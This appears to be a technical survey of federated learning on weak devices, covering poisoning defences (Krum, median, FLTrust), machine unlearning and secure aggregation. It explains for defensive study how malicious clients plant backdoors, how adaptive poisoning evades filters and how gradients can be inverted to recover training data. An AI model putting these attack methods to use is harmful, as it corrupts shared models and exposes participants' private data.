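# Where poisoning defences and machine unlearning can run in federated learning with weak clients

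## Federated learning with weak clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. A server coordinates the training. The participants, called clients, train the model on their own data and send the server only the resulting changes to the model. A client can be a phone, a sensor, a hospital or a bank. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) lists some later uses: next-word prediction, emoji suggestions and smart replies on Google's Android, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and joint projects among hospitals and among banks.

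Because the data stays with the clients, the server cannot use it to check whether a client is honest, and it cannot delete a record from it. Some part of the system still has to keep harmful contributions out of the model and remove a participant's influence when that person asks or turns out to have been an attacker. Both tasks require computation, communication and time, which many clients have little of.

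### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds a model with parameters $w_t$, a long vector of numbers. It picks a random fraction $C$ of its $K$ clients and sends them $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ then runs ordinary gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples: it cuts them into batches of size $B$, takes one step per batch to reduce the model's error, and goes through the whole set $E$ times. It returns its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server replaces the old model with the weighted mean of what came back:

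$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients that took part and $n$ is the number of examples they hold in total. A client with 300 examples out of 1,000 gets a weight of 0.3. Each client can instead send only its update, the difference between its new parameters and $w_t$. The server then adds the weighted mean of the updates to $w_t$, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one. Most work on attacks and unlearning uses this form.

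A client could also compute and send a single gradient. McMahan and colleagues instead had clients do more computation between exchanges, and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised gradient descent. Averaging whole networks works because every client in a round starts from the same parameters. When the researchers averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random values, the combined network performed badly.

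The server has to trust each client's reported example count, $n_k$, because it cannot see the examples. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to keep an update once the server had applied it, but several unlearning methods depend on those updates.

### What makes a client weak

A weak client has far less computing power, bandwidth or availability than the server, and often falls short in more than one of these. Even an expensive phone is weak in this sense, but a hospital with its own data centre is not.

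*Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) measured how much computing a recent phone can do. They froze a language model with 3 billion parameters and trained only an adapter (a small set of extra weights) on one user's 405 past product reviews. On an iPhone 17 Pro, the run took 1.74 hours and 47% of a battery charge. The operating system kills any app that uses more than about 6 GB of memory, half of what the phone has. Heat cut the training speed to roughly half its initial rate, and most of that drop came within minutes. Training on a history of 987 reviews drained a full battery before the run finished. Each run trained one user's private adapter rather than carrying out a federated round, but the rates of about 0.01 seconds and 0.04 joules per token (a word or a piece of one) should carry over.

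Deployed federated systems have trained only models far below that size. Daly, Eichner and colleagues at Google reported in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) that such systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, and that memory and computation on the phone had become the main bottleneck. In 2016, McMahan and colleagues had assumed that communication was the main constraint and that computation added almost no burden. Google has since built a system around enclaves, which are hardware-isolated parts of a processor whose running code outsiders can check. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* notes that the earlier systems computed gradients on the device, which limited the size of the model.

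Microcontrollers are several orders of magnitude less capable. In *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026), an ESP32-S3 chip takes about nine minutes to train a 20,595-parameter model for twenty passes over 90 small images, using about 750 kB of working memory. Even that would not fit on the devices used in *RockNet* (Gräfe, Mager and colleagues, 2025), which run at 64 MHz and have 256 kB of memory. Gräfe and colleagues point out that federated learning suits such hardware poorly because every device has to train the entire model. They instead split the model across devices, which is acceptable in a single factory or home where the devices may share data with each other.

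Mobile speeds worldwide averaged 105.70 megabits per second for downloads and 14.78 for uploads in December 2025, according to the Speedtest Global Index figures in TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026). At those speeds, an update for a model of 10 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes 3 seconds to download and 22 seconds to upload. All 3 billion parameters of the model on the iPhone, at two bytes each, would take 54 minutes to upload. Any defence that makes a client send extra material, such as a proof or an additional encrypted message, therefore adds to the upload, which is the slower direction.

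Availability is the least obvious of the three. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) separates hard constraints (the device is on, has a connection, and the operating system permits the job) from soft ones that avoid inconveniencing the user (typically that the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network), and all of them must hold at once. *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (Garg, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gathers figures from several production systems and traces. Mean availability ranged from 15% to about 50% of clients, falling as low as 10% during the hours when people use their phones and rising as high as 80% when the phones are charging. In Google's system, nearly 22% of updates arrived too late to count.

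Clients' availability windows are also short. *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021) used a week of records from 136,000 phone users and found that up to 70% of clients stay available for less than ten minutes. In ten minutes, the iPhone above can process roughly 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, depending on how hot it already is. One pass over the 405 reviews requires processing more than 200,000 tokens.

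### Why being offline can matter as much as being slow

The server can accommodate a slow client by waiting longer, assigning it less work, or accepting its update late. An offline client sends nothing, however long the server waits that day. Saving half-finished work on the phone helps less than one might expect because, as Garg and colleagues observe, the global model keeps changing while the phone is offline, so the saved gradients are stale when it reconnects.

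In plain training, dropouts are easy to handle. Google's system selects more devices per round than it needs and lets some drop out, according to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019). This works because one phone is usually about as good as another, but McMahan and colleagues warned that speakers of American and British English probably plug in their phones at different times, so the absence of some phones can skew the data.

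The remedy fails when the server needs one particular phone, because that phone holds part of a cryptographic secret or the data that somebody wants removed. *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure* (2026) examines a trace in which most devices were available less than 40% of the time. If a protocol needs the same client at three unrelated moments, a client with 40% availability will be there for all three about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Real absences cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why the number of times a protocol has to reach the same client can matter more than how long each step takes.

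### Poisoning, with five clients

In a simple example, five clients have equal amounts of data, and each sends an update that is a single number. Four clients are honest and send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. The fifth sends 50. The mean is 54 / 5 = 10.8, whereas the mean of the four honest updates is 1.0.

The fifth client can also move the mean to any value $m$ by sending $5m - 4$. For example, sending −54 gives a mean of −10. The attacker needs only a rough idea of what the others will send. With more honest clients, it has to send a more extreme value, but it can still move the mean as far as it wants. Among 999 honest clients near 1.0, it sends about 9,800 to get the same mean of 10.8. If the server weights clients by the number of examples they declare, the attacker can inflate that number as well.

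A server that receives all five values detects the 50 immediately and can switch to robust aggregation, which combines updates so that a few malicious clients cannot move the result far. Under secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, the server receives 54 and cannot tell which client sent what.

Sending 50 is a crude attack. A fifth client that sends 1.3 instead moves the mean to 1.06 and looks much like the client that sent 1.1, and it can repeat this every round. Real updates have thousands or millions of entries, which makes an attack far easier to hide. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that malicious updates can keep plausible values, distances and directions while still degrading the model.

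Researchers classify poisoning by the attacker's goal and means. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to perform worse overall. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants errors on chosen inputs and normal behaviour elsewhere, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the attack. The best-known targeted attack is the backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels in the corner of an image.

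An attacker can poison either the data or the updates. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples, for instance by swapping their labels (label flipping), and then trains as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly, like the client that sends 50. Model poisoning gives the attacker more power because the update doesn't have to be one that training on some dataset could produce. The danger of data poisoning is open to dispute. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites experiments in which poisoning with wrong labels was largely ineffective in federated settings, possibly because averaging dilutes the poisoned signal.

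### Removing what a client contributed

Federated unlearning means changing a federated model so that it behaves as if certain clients or data had never contributed. Operators can use it to respond to erasure requests under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay, for instance once they withdraw consent. They can also use it to repair a model when they discover an attacker after the server has averaged the attacker's updates into it.

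These uses differ in whom the operator can ask for help. A person who leaves may be willing to run a last computation on their phone, but the operator should not let an attacker do the same. *Federated Unlearning* (Romandini, Mora and colleagues, 2024) warns that a malicious client could request unlearning to plant a backdoor during the procedure.

A federated model can memorise a client's training data even though the data never leaves the phone, so it may need to forget that data later. Romandini and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers with and without one particular client. On a dataset of bird pictures spread evenly over the clients, accuracy on the client's own training images was 99.5% with the client and 68% without it, while accuracy on unseen test images hardly differed (70.66% with the client, 69.4% without it).

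Waiting does not reliably remove a departed client's influence from the model. The same researchers simulated a federation of 500 clients in which one client left at round 50 of 100. When clients held similar data, the final model still did better on the departed client's images than a model trained without that client. When clients held very different data, the departed client's influence faded after a few rounds.

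The server also cannot remove an attacker's influence just by subtracting its update once later rounds have built on it. Subtraction works after a single round of the five-client example. If the server kept the attacker's update of 50, it computes (54 − 50) / 4 and gets 1.0. But suppose the model started at 0, so that it stands at 10.8 after the first round, and the four honest clients alone pull it back to 1.0 in a second round. If the server then subtracts the attacker's share of the first round (50 / 5 = 10), the model lands at −9, because the honest updates in the second round were a response to the attack. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Unlearning*, use the term "knowledge permeation" for the way each round spreads the target client's influence into the other clients' updates.

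An unlearning request can cover a client, a sample or a class. *Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026), a benchmark for unlearning in medical imaging, denotes the data to forget as $D_f$ and the remaining data as $D_r$. If a hospital leaves the federation, $D_f$ is its whole dataset. If one patient withdraws, $D_f$ is part of one hospital's dataset. If the federation retires a diagnostic label, $D_f$ is every image with that label at every hospital, so no single client holds all of it. Client removal is the most important case for dealing with attackers, and the one where the data to forget is most likely to have gone offline with its owner.

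### Exact and approximate unlearning

Retraining from scratch, without the data to forget, sets the standard. Exact unlearning guarantees the same result as retraining. As training involves chance (which clients take part, in what order they see their examples), "the same" refers to the distribution of possible models and not to one set of parameters. Approximate unlearning settles for close. Romandini and colleagues express the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical:

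$$\mathrm{KL}\big(g(w^{u}),\, g(w^{r})\big) = 0 \ \text{ (exact)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(g(w^{u}),\, g(w^{r})\big) < \epsilon \ \text{ (approximate)}$$

where $w^u$ is the unlearned model, $w^r$ the retrained one, $g$ any function an attacker might use to extract information from a model, and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance.

Some exact methods avoid full retraining. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions SISA, which divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and, on a deletion request, retrains only the model whose shard contained the data. In the federated version, the shards are clusters of clients, so fewer clients have to come back for retraining. Most methods for weak clients are approximate because even this requires some clients to return. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (Ng, Daluwatta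 and colleagues, 2026) describes waking intermittently available devices for a later clean-up as highly disruptive, and favours methods that leave the work to the server.

### How to tell whether a model has forgotten

The most direct way to check unlearning is to retrain a model without the forgotten data and compare it with the unlearned model. Comparing their behaviour is usually more informative than measuring the distance between their parameters, because even two models retrained with different random seeds may have very different parameters and make the same predictions. The first behaviours to compare are accuracy on the forgotten data and on the retained data.

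Low accuracy on the forgotten data is not enough to show that unlearning has worked. On a set of blood-cell images in Chen and Shu's benchmark, the original model classified 48.5% of the departing client's images correctly, and the retrained model still classified 40.7% correctly because other clients hold similar images. Wei and colleagues argue that unlearning should leave such shared knowledge alone. They say that erasing it damages the model, especially for retained clients whose data resembles the deleted data, and that the erasure does not last because the model relearns the knowledge from those clients. Gradient ascent, a method that pushes the model towards errors on the data to forget, reduced accuracy on the departing client's images to 0%, but it also reduced accuracy on the retained data to 7.3%, compared with 60.4% for the retrained model.

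Some unlearning requests barely test a method. On tissue images, the original model got only 5.4% of the departing client's images right and the retrained model 2.3%, and every method that stayed close to retraining looked equally good. Chen and Shu conclude that the difficulty of the request, more than the choice of method, determines whether a benchmark can distinguish between methods. Many published comparisons use easy requests, so near-ties in them are weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

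An unlearned model can also match a retrained model's accuracy and still leak whether a record was in the training set. In a membership inference attack, the attacker guesses this from the model's outputs for the record, because models tend to be more confident about examples they have seen. In one image-segmentation task, gradient ascent came within 0.01 of the retrained model on both the forgotten and the retained data, but Chen and Shu's attack against it still scored 0.769, where 0.5 means blind guessing.

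Attack scores near 0.5 need careful interpretation. *Split Federated Unlearning* (2026) treats 50% as chance-level guessing and explicitly not as certified forgetting. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that no set of attacks can certify the absence of a leak, since a better attack may exist. In Chen and Shu's tests, a simple attack on the whole population stayed near chance, but one that judged each record separately found traces that several unlearning methods had left behind. The right target is also not always 50%. Quirks of the data can push the absolute score below that, so *EASE* (2026) reports the gap between the attack's success on the unlearned model and on the retrained model.

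Experimenters can test the removal of attackers more concretely by planting a backdoor through one client, unlearning that client, and counting how often the trigger still works.

Almost all of these tests need something an operator does not have. In deployment, nobody has the retrained model, because anyone who did would use it. Only the target client can measure accuracy on its own data, if it is still available and willing. Published results therefore show how a method behaved in simulation, and an operator has to trust that it will behave the same way on a real request.

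### Three questions for every arrangement

A defence or an unlearning method can run on the server, on the clients, on a second server or in an enclave. These arrangements differ in which parties do the computation, what data the server can read, and which parties must be online.

Federated averaging without any defence has few requirements. Clients train, the server sees every update and averages them, and any available clients can take part. Retraining from scratch requires much more computation, because every retained client has to train again, possibly for as many rounds as the first time. The server sees no more than before, but the clients that supplied the original data have to return, including phones that their owners have since replaced.

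## A server that reads every update: Krum and FLTrust

The defence that adds the least work for a weak client runs entirely on the server. Clients train and upload as in federated averaging, and the server receives every update in the clear and applies robust aggregation. A phone uploads once and can then go offline. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) required the defence to add no work for clients. This approach weakens privacy, since a server that holds a client's update can sometimes reconstruct the data behind it.

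### The median and the trimmed mean

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately and keeps the middle one. In the five-client example the sorted values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50, so the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest values and averages the rest. With $k = 1$ the server drops 0.9 and 50 and gets (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3, or about 1.03. Raising the 50 to 50 million would not change either result.

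The attacker still has a little influence. If it sends a very low number instead, the server drops 1.1 rather than 0.9, and the trimmed mean becomes 0.97. The attacker has more influence when the honest clients' numbers are further apart. If they had sent −2, 0, 2 and 4, which also have a mean of 1, the attacker could have set either the median or the trimmed mean to anything from 0 to 2.

The server also has to choose $k$ in advance, and $k$ should be at least the number of attackers. Because the server drops $2k$ values, the rule cannot work once half the clients are malicious.

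### Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, compared whole updates instead of single parameters. ("Byzantine" means a participant that may behave in any way.) They first proved that a weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights cannot withstand even one attacker, so reweighting the mean does not help.

The server could instead select the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding attackers can defeat this rule. If the example had a sixth client and the two attackers sent 50 and 10.8, the mean of all six updates would be exactly 10.8. The mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the updates, so the server would select 10.8.

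Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. Let $n$ be the number of updates and $f$ the number of malicious ones the server wants to withstand. Each update $g_i$ gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other updates nearest to $g_i$. The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. If several updates tie, it takes the one from the client with the smallest identifier. In the original example $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, so each score covers the two nearest updates.

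| Client | Update | Two nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.1 (or 0.9) | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.1 (or 0.9) | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 |
| 5 | 50 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 2,391.21 + 2,401 = 4,792.21 |

Clients 1 and 4 tie, and the server applies client 1's update of 1.0.

To withstand $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$. At least $n - 2f - 2$ of the neighbours it counts for any update are honest, so the condition guarantees at least one honest neighbour, and Krum can select a malicious update only if it lies close to honest ones. Krum therefore needs at least five clients to withstand one attacker and seven to withstand two.

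The condition has to hold among the clients that take part in each round, which matters when clients are often offline. If 20% of a large federation is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random, Krum can withstand three attackers, but about one round in eight will contain four or more. Blanchard and colleagues also treat an update that a malicious machine fails to send as a vector of zeros. A federated server should instead run Krum only on the updates that arrive, because if many phones dropped out, their zero vectors would be at distance zero from each other and Krum could select one of them.

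The server computes a distance for every pair of updates, and each distance takes about $d$ operations for a model with $d$ parameters. With $n$ clients, the total is of order $n^2 d$, plus some sorting, whereas averaging takes only $nd$. With 100 clients and 10 million parameters, there are 4,950 pairs and about 50 billion squared differences, which a modern graphics processor can compute in about a second. With 10,000 clients, the work grows ten-thousandfold, and storing the updates takes 400 GB at four bytes per parameter. The operator still has to provide this computation and memory, rather than the phones.

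### How much Krum guarantees

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's choice points, on average, roughly in the direction of the true gradient $g$, provided that

$$\eta(n, f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

Here $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient, and $\eta$ is a factor that grows with $n$ and $f$. For five clients and one attacker, $\eta$ is about 4.2, so with a true gradient of 1.0 the typical distance must be below 0.24, as it is in the example. For 100 clients and 20 attackers, $\eta$ is about 36, so the distance must be below roughly 3% of the true gradient. Gradients from small batches are seldom that precise. Late in training, the true gradient also shrinks while the noise remains, so the proof only shows that the model reaches a region where the gradient is small.

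The proof further assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, which phones with different owners do not.

Krum also discards most honest clients' updates because it keeps only one update. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates and usually performs better. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after Krum appeared. They also tightened the known bounds for Krum.

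Distance-based rules have another weakness, which grows with the size of the model. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters, the distance between them is 10 (0.01 times the square root of a million). An attacker can stay within that distance by matching an honest update almost everywhere and changing a single parameter by 10. To counter this, Bulyan first uses Krum to select a set of updates, as *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation* (2025) describes. It then takes a trimmed average of each parameter across that set, which discards the most extreme values.

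### FLTrust: comparing updates with the server's own

The median, Krum and Bulyan all assume that most clients are honest and that honest clients send similar updates. Cao and colleagues gave the server an independent basis for comparison by having it collect a small, clean training set, which they call the root dataset. Each round then runs as follows.

1. The clients train and return their updates $g_i$ as usual.
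2. Meanwhile the server trains the same model on the root dataset and obtains a reference update $g_0$.
3. For each client the server computes the cosine similarity $c_i$ between $g_i$ and $g_0$. It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The client's trust score is $c_i$, or zero if $c_i$ is negative.
4. The server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$.
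5. It takes the mean of the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j \max(0, c_j)} \sum_i \max(0, c_i)\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$$

With one parameter, every update points either the same way as the reference or the opposite way, so a model with two parameters is a better example. Suppose the reference update is (5, 0) and two of four clients are malicious.

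| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (4, 3) |
| Honest | (4, −3) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (4, −3) |
| Malicious | (14, 48) | 0.28 | 0.28 | (1.4, 4.8) |
| Malicious | (−50, 0) | −1 | 0 | no weight |

The plain mean is (−7, 12), FLTrust gives about (3.6, 0.7), and the honest clients alone would have given (4, 0). The first attacker still has some effect, but it cannot increase it by sending a longer vector. It also cannot gain weight by overstating its example count, because the formula does not use example counts.

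Cao and colleagues tested the rule on a set of handwritten digits, removing one part at a time. Without the cut at zero, the error rate rose to 0.90 under most attacks, the same as random guessing among ten digits. Without rescaling, a backdoor attack that sent enlarged updates raised the error rate to 0.94. Training on the root dataset alone gave an error rate of 0.21, against 0.05 for the full method, so using the clients' data still improved accuracy.

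FLTrust also has a proven bound on its final error that holds for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes that the training problem is convex, which is not true of neural networks, and that the root dataset comes from the same distribution as the clients' data. The bound grows with the number of parameters and shrinks as the root dataset grows, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof for a network with millions of parameters and a root dataset of 100 examples.

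### Where the clean data comes from

Cao and colleagues found in their tests that a root dataset of 100 examples was enough, and an operator can often pay people to produce that many. The researchers cite Google, which had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create such data for next-word prediction, and suggest hiring workers to label digits. In their main experiments, however, they drew the root dataset at random from the clients' clean data, which a real server cannot do. Google's employees also may not type like Gboard's users worldwide.

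They therefore also tested skewed root datasets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a representative root dataset has 10% of its examples in each class. When 40% came from one class, the error under the worst attack rose from 0.20 to 0.27. At 60% it reached 0.68, and at 80% the model did no better than guessing, even without an attacker. An operator who collects data carelessly can therefore do as much damage as an attacker. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may also fail if someone poisons the root dataset itself.

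In *GuardFed*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extend a small clean set with synthetic examples, but the larger set may still not resemble the clients' data. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) object that a root dataset breaks the principle that the server stores no client data. This objection is weak where employees or hired labellers can produce the examples, but stronger for medical scans, because representative scans have to come from patients.

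### The original experiments

The first version of the Krum paper contained no experiments. The published version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), used 60,000 images of digits and a spam dataset of 4,601 messages. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, was unimpressed because Krum did far worse than plain averaging when there were no attackers, and helped only once about a third of the machines were malicious.

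Three years later Cao and colleagues compared the rules on six datasets, mostly with 100 clients of whom 20 were malicious. They gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of attackers, which no real server would know. The attackers knew every honest update and the server's rule, and they looked for updates that the rule would accept and that pushed the model as far as possible in the wrong direction. The table below shows the results on CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed data. The first four columns of figures are error rates, and the last is how often the model assigned images with a trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

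| Rule | No attack | Attack on Krum | Attack on median and trimmed mean | Attack on FLTrust | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Krum | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| FLTrust | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Krum more than tripled the error when there was no attack, and the attack designed for it left the model no better than guessing. The median and the trimmed mean raised the error less without an attack but gave no useful protection against the backdoor. FLTrust performed almost as well throughout as averaging does without an attack. It withstood attacks tailored to it with 40% to 60% of clients malicious, depending on the dataset. FLTrust's designers, who reported these figures, acknowledge that stronger attacks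 on it may exist.

### Attackers who adapt

More recent attacks need far less knowledge. The attacker in *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) has only what every client has, which is its own data and the global model that the server sends out. After each round, the attacker tests whether the new model shows traces of its last contribution. If it finds none, it makes its next update more like an ordinary one, and if it finds some, it attacks harder.

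With one malicious client out of ten and evenly distributed data, a simple backdoor succeeded against Krum 0.2% of the time on pictures of clothing and 3% of the time on CIFAR-10. The adaptive version raised those rates to 99.8% and 100%. On CIFAR-10, it also raised the success rate from 0.8% to 82% against Bulyan, and from 18% to 29% against the median, which had been the weakest of the three against the simple attack. Krum is the most vulnerable to the adaptive version because it applies a single update, so if it selects the attacker's, the attacker supplies the entire change to the model.

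Two features of the design favour the attacker. The attacker took part in every round, whereas a phone in a large federation takes part rarely and gets little feedback. For each defence, McGaughey and colleagues also report the attacker's best result from three ways of measuring resemblance to ordinary updates. One of those measures left the success rate against Krum at 2.5%, and an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule could choose a measure that works poorly. FLTrust was not among the nine defences they tested.

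Mouri and colleagues did test it, using attackers that cannot communicate with one another. Each compromised device uses past global models to estimate how much honest updates vary, then shifts its own honest update by about that much in the opposite direction. With 20% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean lost 51 percentage points of accuracy, the median 26 and Multi-Krum 22. FLTrust lost 9, and was the only tested defence that Mouri and colleagues credit with holding up across all six datasets. They note that 20% of a million-device federation means 200,000 compromised phones, but malware that works without central coordination makes such a number less far-fetched.

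Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *EnCAgg* that defences with a clean reference set, such as FLTrust, degrade severely when attackers alternate between honest and malicious rounds. FLTrust computes its scores afresh each round, so past good behaviour doesn't raise an attacker's score. The damage would therefore have to come from rounds in which many attackers strike together. Zhang and colleagues replace the clean data with a few clients that the server knows to be honest, so the server must still have a source it can trust.

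No rule is clearly best. In *Compression Footprints*, the newly proposed rule came first in only 7 of 18 settings when 9 of the 25 clients were malicious, and those tests used evenly distributed data, the easiest case for a filter. A filter also cannot undo a bad update it has let through, which is what recovery methods such as FedRecover are for.

### Honest clients who look like attackers

A filter can also reject honest users. Suppose the attacker in the five-client example were instead an honest user who writes in another dialect and whose data yields an update of 3.0. The plain mean would give that user a fifth of the weight and return 1.4. The median and Krum would both return 1.0 in every round, so the model would learn almost nothing from that dialect.

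The server receives only the number 3.0, which an attacker could also have sent. Blanchard and colleagues list biased local datasets, along with software bugs and attackers, among the failures that Krum should tolerate. That makes sense for machines in a data centre that share one dataset, but in a federation of phones, a phone is often asked to take part because its data is unusual.

Uneven data also helps attackers. Li and colleagues point out that when honest updates differ widely, a small malicious change is hard to distinguish from them. The same thing happened in the trimmed-mean example, where wider disagreement gave the attacker more room. Tightening the filter then rejects more honest clients, while loosening it admits more attackers.

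Commey, Sarpong and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning*, measured how much this can reduce accuracy. They spread digit images unevenly over 100 clients and had 30% of the clients train on wrong labels. Plain averaging reached 95.3% accuracy and Krum reached 85.3%, so Krum reduced accuracy more than the attack did. With half the clients malicious, which is beyond Krum's limit, Krum's accuracy on pictures of clothing fell to 0.33%. Guessing would give 10%, so the model had evidently learned the attackers' labels.

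Their own server tests each client's model on 200 clean examples and rejects models with a high loss. It kept 96.7% accuracy on digits with half the clients malicious. The server accepted any loss below 2.5, which is lenient, since a model that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of about 2.3 on the usual cross-entropy measure. This test catches models that are confidently wrong, such as those trained on wrong labels, but would probably miss a careful backdoor.

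FLTrust compares each client's update with a reference update computed from the root dataset, rather than with the majority of clients. An update at right angles to the reference gets no weight, even if the client is honest. FLTrust is therefore most likely to wrongly exclude clients whose data the root dataset doesn't represent, and the operator can try to reduce these errors by collecting better examples.

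### What the server can learn from an update

Every rule in this section needs individual updates, because Krum measures distances between them, the median sorts their entries, and FLTrust compares each with its reference. In some client-side defences, clients send a short fingerprint for the check instead of the full update, but here the server receives every update in full. Commey and colleagues assume a server that follows the protocol but may try to infer information from what it receives. None of these rules protects clients against such a server.

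Gradient inversion recovers training data from a client's update. In the simplest case, it takes one division per pixel. Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies the input by weights and adds a constant (the bias), and a client sends the gradient from a single image. For each unit in that layer, the weight gradient is $\delta x$ and the bias gradient is $\delta$, where $x$ is the image and $\delta$ measures how strongly the error responds to that unit. If two pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.7 and $\delta$ is 0.5, the client uploads 0.10, 0.35 and 0.5. The server divides the first two numbers by the third to recover the pixels exactly.

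Other network designs don't allow this shortcut, so the server has to search. It starts with a random image, computes the gradient that image would have produced, and adjusts the image until its gradient matches the client's. The search is most likely to succeed when the client computed a single gradient on one or a few examples.

Larger batches make inversion harder because the client sends a mixture of the images' gradients. If the batch also contains a second image with pixels 0.9 and 0.1 and a $\delta$ of 0.3, the same division returns about 0.46 and 0.48, which match neither image. But if a unit responds to only one image in the batch, its gradient still reveals that image, and a server that breaks the protocol could send out a model built to contain such units.

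Recognisable images are also much harder to recover when clients take many local steps. In federated averaging, a client with 320 examples and a batch size of 32 takes ten steps per pass and uploads only the total change. The server knows the parameters at the first step but not at the later ones, so it has to reconstruct the path of the training as well as the data. It may still be able to infer coarser facts, such as which classes a client holds.

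Krum's proof treats each upload as a single gradient, and in Cao and colleagues' experiments clients took one step per round on batches of 32 or 64 examples. The published evidence for these rules therefore comes largely from the setting where local training protects clients' data least. More local steps would hide the data better, but they would also let clients with different data drift further apart, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. Larger batches help with both privacy and defence, because a batch four times as large mixes more examples together and halves the noise in an honest gradient. However, the phone then has to process four times as many examples in every step.

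## A server that sees only the sum: secure aggregation

Federated averaging needs only the sum of the clients' updates, so the server can train the model without reading any individual update. Secure aggregation gives the server only that sum. Most later protocols build on the one in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017), designed at Google for phones that may drop out at any moment. *SoK*, a survey by Mansouri, Önen and colleagues, counts 37 cryptographic secure aggregation schemes for federated learning.

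Bonawitz and colleagues had a keyboard model in mind. Such a model often has parameters for each word in its vocabulary, and a word's parameters change only if the user typed that word, so one phone's update can reveal which words its owner typed. The sum reveals only that someone in the group typed them. If the server wants to weight clients by their number of examples, each client multiplies its update by that number and sends the number as one extra entry. The server then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of examples.

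### Masks that cancel

Suppose three clients hold the updates 1, 2 and 3, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that 120 becomes 20 and −33 becomes 67. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number from 0 to 99. The client with the lower number adds it to its update, and the other client subtracts it. If clients 1 and 2 agree on 37, clients 1 and 3 on 82, and clients 2 and 3 on 54, they upload:

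- Client 1: 1 + 37 + 82 = 120, which becomes 20
- Client 2: 2 − 37 + 54 = 19
- Client 3: 3 − 82 − 54 = −133, which becomes 67

The server adds 20, 19 and 67 and gets 106, which is 6 modulo 100. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and only the sum of the updates remains.

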